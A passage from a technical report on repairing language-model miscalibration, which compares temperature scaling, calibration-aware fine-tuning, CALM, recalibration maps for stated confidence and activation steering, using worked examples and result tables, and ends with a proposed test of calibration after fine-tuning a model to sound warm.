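After scaling, the model still chooses A. If the right answer is B, the model is still wrong, but with lower confidence. If a second question has the same four logits but A is right, the model gives A a probability of 0.81 on both questions before scaling and 0.49 on both after it. No other temperature would give the two answers different probabilities.

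With only two options, scaling also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, but with more options it may not. Suppose a third question has logits of 3, 2, −7 and −7, so nearly all the probability is on the first two options. The probability of its top answer falls from 0.73 at T = 1 to 0.59 at T = 2.5. For the question in the table, it falls from 0.81 to 0.49, so the two questions switch order. AUROC can therefore move slightly in either direction.

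A more flexible formula doesn't avoid these limits. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the chosen option. Matrix scaling would therefore change the model's answer for some logits, unless it reduces to temperature scaling.

The guarantee covers a single choice among fixed options. It can fail for free text, because systems usually apply the temperature to each token separately. Suppose a model begins its answer with one name 40% of the time and then always stops. The other 60% of the time it begins with a second name, which it completes in one way 70% of the time and in another way 30%. The most probable full answer is the second name with its usual completion, at 42%. At a temperature of 2, that answer falls to 33% and the first name rises to 45%, becoming the most probable answer. Mattei and Loureiro also give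 a toy language model in which raising the temperature over part of its range makes the whole text less varied.

### One temperature for three tasks

The most encouraging result comes from a quick, early experiment by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. They tested a model that they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three evaluations. They published calibration curves but no error figures, so "largely" is a judgement from the plots.

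The formula for the optimum of RLHF suggests when a single temperature should work. Training multiplies the starting probability π₀ of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If the reward happens to rise in step with the starting model's own log probability, so that r = c × ln π₀ plus a constant, then

π ∝ π₀^(1 + c/β).

In this case, training multiplies every logit by the same number. With c/β = 1.5, that number is 2.5, so starting logits of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0 become 3, 1, 0 and 0, and dividing by 2.5 recovers the original logits exactly. But if the reward also adds 1 to the logit of option B, the result is 3, 2, 0 and 0, and no temperature recovers the original logits.

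Real training won't match this ideal case, though Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern consistent with it. On a test of gender bias, RLHF models had scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. The researchers also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so their calibration result is weak evidence about current chat models.

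### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues repaired the model itself with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which further trains a preference-trained chat model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct letter. The method can include a penalty on calibration error, but they left it out of the main version because it made little difference. The main version is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on exam questions, much like the training that improved calibration in the studies by Yaldiz and colleagues and in *Know When You're Wrong*.

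They trained on a mixture of MMLU, medical exams and OpenBookQA, and tested on new questions from the same mixture and on ARC-Challenge. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) for the letter probabilities.

| Model | Same mixture: before | Temperature | CFT | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
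| Vicuna (7B) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

On the same mixture, CFT cut ECE from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 6.0–11.3% without any training. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did as well as CFT for Tülu 3 and better for Vicuna, but CFT was far better for OLMo 2 and Mistral.

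The comparison also depends on the metric. On the same mixture, temperature scaling beat CFT for all four models on Xiao and colleagues' classwise ECE, which covers the probabilities of all the options. For OLMo 2, classwise ECE was 0.036 with temperature scaling and 0.080 with CFT. CFT's advantage on this mixture is limited to the option the model picks.

CFT raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the same mixture, which temperature scaling can't do. It also seems not to have harmed the models' conversational ability. GPT-4 rated the replies after CFT better than those from before in 46% to 62% of comparisons. These comparisons tested general quality, so a developer who had trained a model to sound warm would still have to check that CFT had preserved the warm tone.

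A second version of the method also trains on the words of the questions and adds the calibration penalty. It raised Tülu 3's accuracy from 62% to 83% on the same mixture but only from 78% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, so most of the gain was probably specific to those question sets. ECE on the same mixture was 0.090, well above CFT's 0.024. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to an accuracy threshold above which a model can't be perfectly calibrated. That threshold may limit what their training can reach, but it doesn't limit calibration as measured by ECE. Replacing every top probability with the model's overall accuracy would bring ECE to zero at any accuracy above chance, without changing any answers.

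### Why one temperature may not fit every dataset

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence on average across a set of questions. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature, the model's average log loss on the questions used for fitting equals the average log loss expected if its probabilities were correct. Overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others, and how much they cancel depends on which questions are in the set.

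A temperature that calibrates a model on one exam can leave it miscalibrated on another. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer on two exams with two options per question, and gets 90% right on the easy exam and 60% on the hard one. Calibrating it takes a temperature of 1.3 on the easy exam and 7.3 on the hard one. Using the easy exam's temperature on the hard exam leaves the model 30 points overconfident, and using the hard exam's temperature on the easy exam leaves it 30 points underconfident. Real models can come close to this. For example, the Llama model that Wang and colleagues trained was about equally confident on easy and hard exams.

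Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, make this dependence on the dataset their main argument against the method. In August 2026 they proposed an alternative called CALM, which builds the adjustment into training. It gives every token k in the vocabulary its own temperature τ(k) and offset l(k):

q = softmax(z(k)/τ(k) + l(k)).

Training then has two levels. The lower level adjusts the model's weights to minimize log loss on example answers, given the current temperatures and offsets. The upper level adjusts the temperatures and offsets to maximize the entropy (spread) of the model's predictions on held-out questions, without using their answers. In the worked example, the entropy is 0.67 at T = 1 and 1.25 at T = 2.5. The maximum is 1.39, when all four options are equally likely.

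Fully solving the lower level after every change to the upper one would take far too much compute for a large model, so CALM uses a few trial training steps to estimate how much further the log loss could fall. It then moves all the parameters towards higher entropy, and adds a correction towards lower loss whenever the entropy step doesn't shrink that gap enough.

The study tested the same four model families as Xiao and colleagues, and the two teams share some researchers. In the transfer test, each method was trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies, and tested on multiple-choice exams. In the matched test, training and testing both used exam questions.

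| Model | Transfer: before | Temperature | CFT | CALM | Matched: temperature | CFT | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.241 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.237 | 0.086 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.253 |

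In the matched test, temperature scaling beat both kinds of training on every model. In the transfer test, which applied a temperature fitted on Alpaca to exam questions, it made ECE worse for two of the four models. That test is harsh because it changes both format and subject, and a developer with labelled exam questions would not fit a temperature on Alpaca. When Xiao and colleagues moved a temperature from one set of exams to another, ECE fell for all four models, by 12% to 74%, so a temperature can transfer between exams. But moving one from exam answer letters to conversation is about as big a change as moving it from Alpaca to exams.

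CFT did far worse here than in the earlier study, with an ECE of about 0.24 in the matched test, probably because the training went further. It raised accuracy by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 before, and extra training on exam answers can keep raising confidence after it stops correcting mistakes. Either way, CFT seems to need careful tuning, whereas fitting a temperature has a single best solution.

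CALM transferred best on three of the four models, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy on the exams from 59.8% to 51.6% and Tülu 3's score on a set of five other benchmarks by 5.8 points. Results for these two models also varied noticeably between training runs. The separate temperatures and offsets seem to matter, since a version with one shared temperature left Mistral with an ECE of 0.314 instead of 0.082.

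A more basic worry is that the entropy objective lowers confidence whether or not the model is overconfident, so it would presumably make an underconfident model's calibration worse. The objective also doesn't determine when to stop. Jin and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest ECE, so they still relied on labelled answers to set how far confidence fell.

They also trained on PopQA and tested free-text answers on TriviaQA, measuring the model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that had the same meaning. The average calibration error was 0.085 before training, 0.067 after CALM and 0.111 after the best version of CFT. Most of CALM's gain came from Mistral. This comparison didn't include temperature scaling, so it remains unclear whether CALM beats it on free text.

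### Recalibrating stated confidence

When a model states its confidence as "90%", the number is part of its text, and temperature only changes how randomly the model picks its words. Suppose it would write "90" with probability 0.8 and "80" with probability 0.2, for an average of 88. At T = 2, those probabilities become 0.67 and 0.33, and the average falls only to 86.7.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) measured how sampling temperature affects the stated confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model answered 296 questions ten times each at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Up to about 1.6, its accuracy stayed near 37% and its average stated confidence near 50%. Its answers became less consistent, with the share that matched the most common answer to a question falling from 66% to 30% over the full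 range. Only one model was tested, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect a very different result from other models that tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers.

Fitting a map from stated confidence to observed accuracy on labelled answers can work. If answers marked "90%" are right 60% of the time, the system displays 60%. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting such a map, using half of each dataset to fit it and the other half to test it. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both adjust the log-odds of the stated confidence, but temperature scaling has no offset. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin. The table shows ECE.

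| Model and test | Before | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Qwen2.5 (3B), NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Temperature scaling failed on the trivia questions because it can lower a stated confidence of 80% towards 50% but never below it. An error of 0.302 would remain if every answer had a confidence of 50% and only about 20% were right. Platt scaling has an offset, so it can lower confidence below 50%. On MMLU, where the model was right more often than not, the two methods did about equally well.

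The histogram results look odd because the error rose on MMLU. With thousands of labelled answers, replacing each bin's confidence with its accuracy should bring the error close to zero. That part of the comparison may be flawed, but this doesn't affect the explanation of why temperature scaling alone fails on hard questions.

### Steering against overconfidence

In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues also tried changing the computation that produces a model's stated confidence. They asked small instruction-tuned models a question and then, in a second turn, asked for a confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, they replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one and changed nothing else. The stated confidence dropped sharply in many cases, and they used those cases to find the ten components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that contributed most to the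 high confidence.

The average difference in a component's output between the two versions gives an overconfidence direction v. While the model prepares its confidence, steering replaces the output h of each component with

h − αv,

where α sets the strength. The model has already given its answer by then, so accuracy doesn't change. The table shows the dose-response results, with ECE first and the Brier score second.

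| Strength α | Llama 3.2 (3B), PopQA | Qwen2.5 (3B), NQ-Open | Llama 3.2 (3B), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570, 0.495 | 0.551, 0.485 | 0.171, 0.265 |
| 0.3 | 0.338, 0.287 | 0.295, 0.244 | 0.112, 0.246 |
| 0.4 | 0.196, 0.189 | 0.201, 0.191 | 0.104, 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.063, 0.146 | 0.141, 0.169 | 0.095, 0.243 |
| 0.6 | 0.020, 0.161 | 0.103, 0.159 | 0.087, 0.242 |
| 0.7 | 0.027, 0.163 | 0.142, 0.174 | 0.079, 0.242 |
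| 0.8 | 0.031, 0.163 | 0.201, 0.204 | 0.074, 0.242 |

On the trivia questions, calibration improved as the strength increased to about 0.6, then got worse. The pattern was similar for the larger Qwen2.5 (7B), whose ECE on PopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.068 at a strength of 0.6.

Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, but the Brier scores give a fair idea of how discrimination changed. Llama was right on about 20% of the PopQA questions. A model that stated 20% confidence after every answer would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. At a strength of 0.6, Llama had an ECE of 0.020 and a Brier score of 0.161, so its stated confidence was close to useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. At 0.5, its ECE was three times as high but its Brier score was better, which suggests that its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Qwen was also right on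 about 20% of its questions, and at a strength of 0.8 its ECE and Brier score were both about 0.20, the same as for a model that stated 0% after every answer.

A control experiment on Qwen supports this. Replacing the model's wrong answer with a different wrong answer reduced its preference for high numbers almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. An unrelated phrase of the same length had as large an effect as the correct answer. The direction therefore seems to mark whether the answer is the one the model gave, much like the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Subtracting the direction lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers.

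Steering produced worse-calibrated numbers than Platt scaling in all four of the paper's comparisons. Zhao and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat such methods and present the result mainly as evidence about where overconfidence arises. In practice, steering still needs labelled answers, because finding the best strength requires measuring calibration.

### Repairs for each kind of damage

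The three damaged models from the start of the report show the limits of rescaling. Each gives one level of confidence to half its answers and a lower level to the rest. For the model that lost accuracy, we assume that 78% of the more confident half and 38% of the other half are right. We also assume that each question has two options. The table shows ECE after the best possible temperature fit.

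| Damage | ECE before repair | Best temperature | Multiplier and offset | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises, accuracy stays | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | Nothing |
| Accuracy falls, confidence stays | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 17 points of lost accuracy |
| Confidence stops separating right from wrong | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.00 | AUROC of 0.50 |

A multiplier and an offset can always fit two confidence levels exactly, so the fit would be less exact on real data. A temperature alone would also repair the first model fully if training had multiplied its logits by one number, but here training raised the lower confidence proportionally more, from 0.6 to 0.86.

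If fine-tuning has only raised the model's confidence, temperature scaling is enough to fix it without retraining. If accuracy has fallen, temperature scaling brings confidence in line with the lower accuracy. Restoring the accuracy requires changing the training, for instance by going back to an earlier checkpoint.

The hardest problem to see after temperature scaling is confidence that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, because the model can still look perfectly calibrated. For example, it might give every answer 75% confidence and be right 75% of the time. Fixing this requires a different source of confidence. Sampling more answers won't necessarily provide one. In the models that Huang and colleagues tested, ordinary chat training had already ruined semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning, as a confidence signal.

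A probe that reads the model's internal states may do better than rescaling its stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe on their forecasting model had about half the ECE of stated confidence (0.044 against 0.093) but the same AUROC, so rescaling could probably have done as well. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78, which rescaling could not have done. The probe needed labelled examples from nearly 4,000 questions.

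### Testing the repair after narrow fine-tuning

If a developer trained a chat model to sound warm, fitted a temperature on MMLU and measured ECE on other MMLU questions, the experiments above suggest that calibration would nearly always appear restored. But this result would be weak evidence of how the model behaves with an upset user.

A sounder test would fit the temperature on one task and keep it fixed while measuring calibration on others, including a different exam, free-text questions, and conversational prompts from sad or mistaken users. The starting chat model and a copy trained on neutral replies should go through the same steps, each with its own fitted temperature. If the fitted temperature is higher for the warm model than for the neutral copy on the same questions, and the two are equally accurate, the warm training has probably sharpened the model's probabilities.

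It also helps to fit a second temperature on each test task, purely for comparison. If the frozen temperature fails on conversational prompts but one fitted to them works, temperature scaling can repair the model's confidence, but only for someone who has labelled conversations. If the second temperature also fails, the model may need an offset, or its confidence may no longer track accuracy at all. Setting a minimum of T = 1, as Mattei and Loureiro suggest, prevents a small and easy fitting set from making the model more confident than it was before scaling.

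Each result should include accuracy and AUROC as well as ECE, before and after scaling. Temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy and barely changes AUROC, so if either is lower in the warm model than in the neutral copy, it will stay lower even if ECE improves. Stated confidence needs a separate recalibration function and test, because a temperature fitted to the probabilities of answer letters doesn't correct the confidence numbers a model writes.
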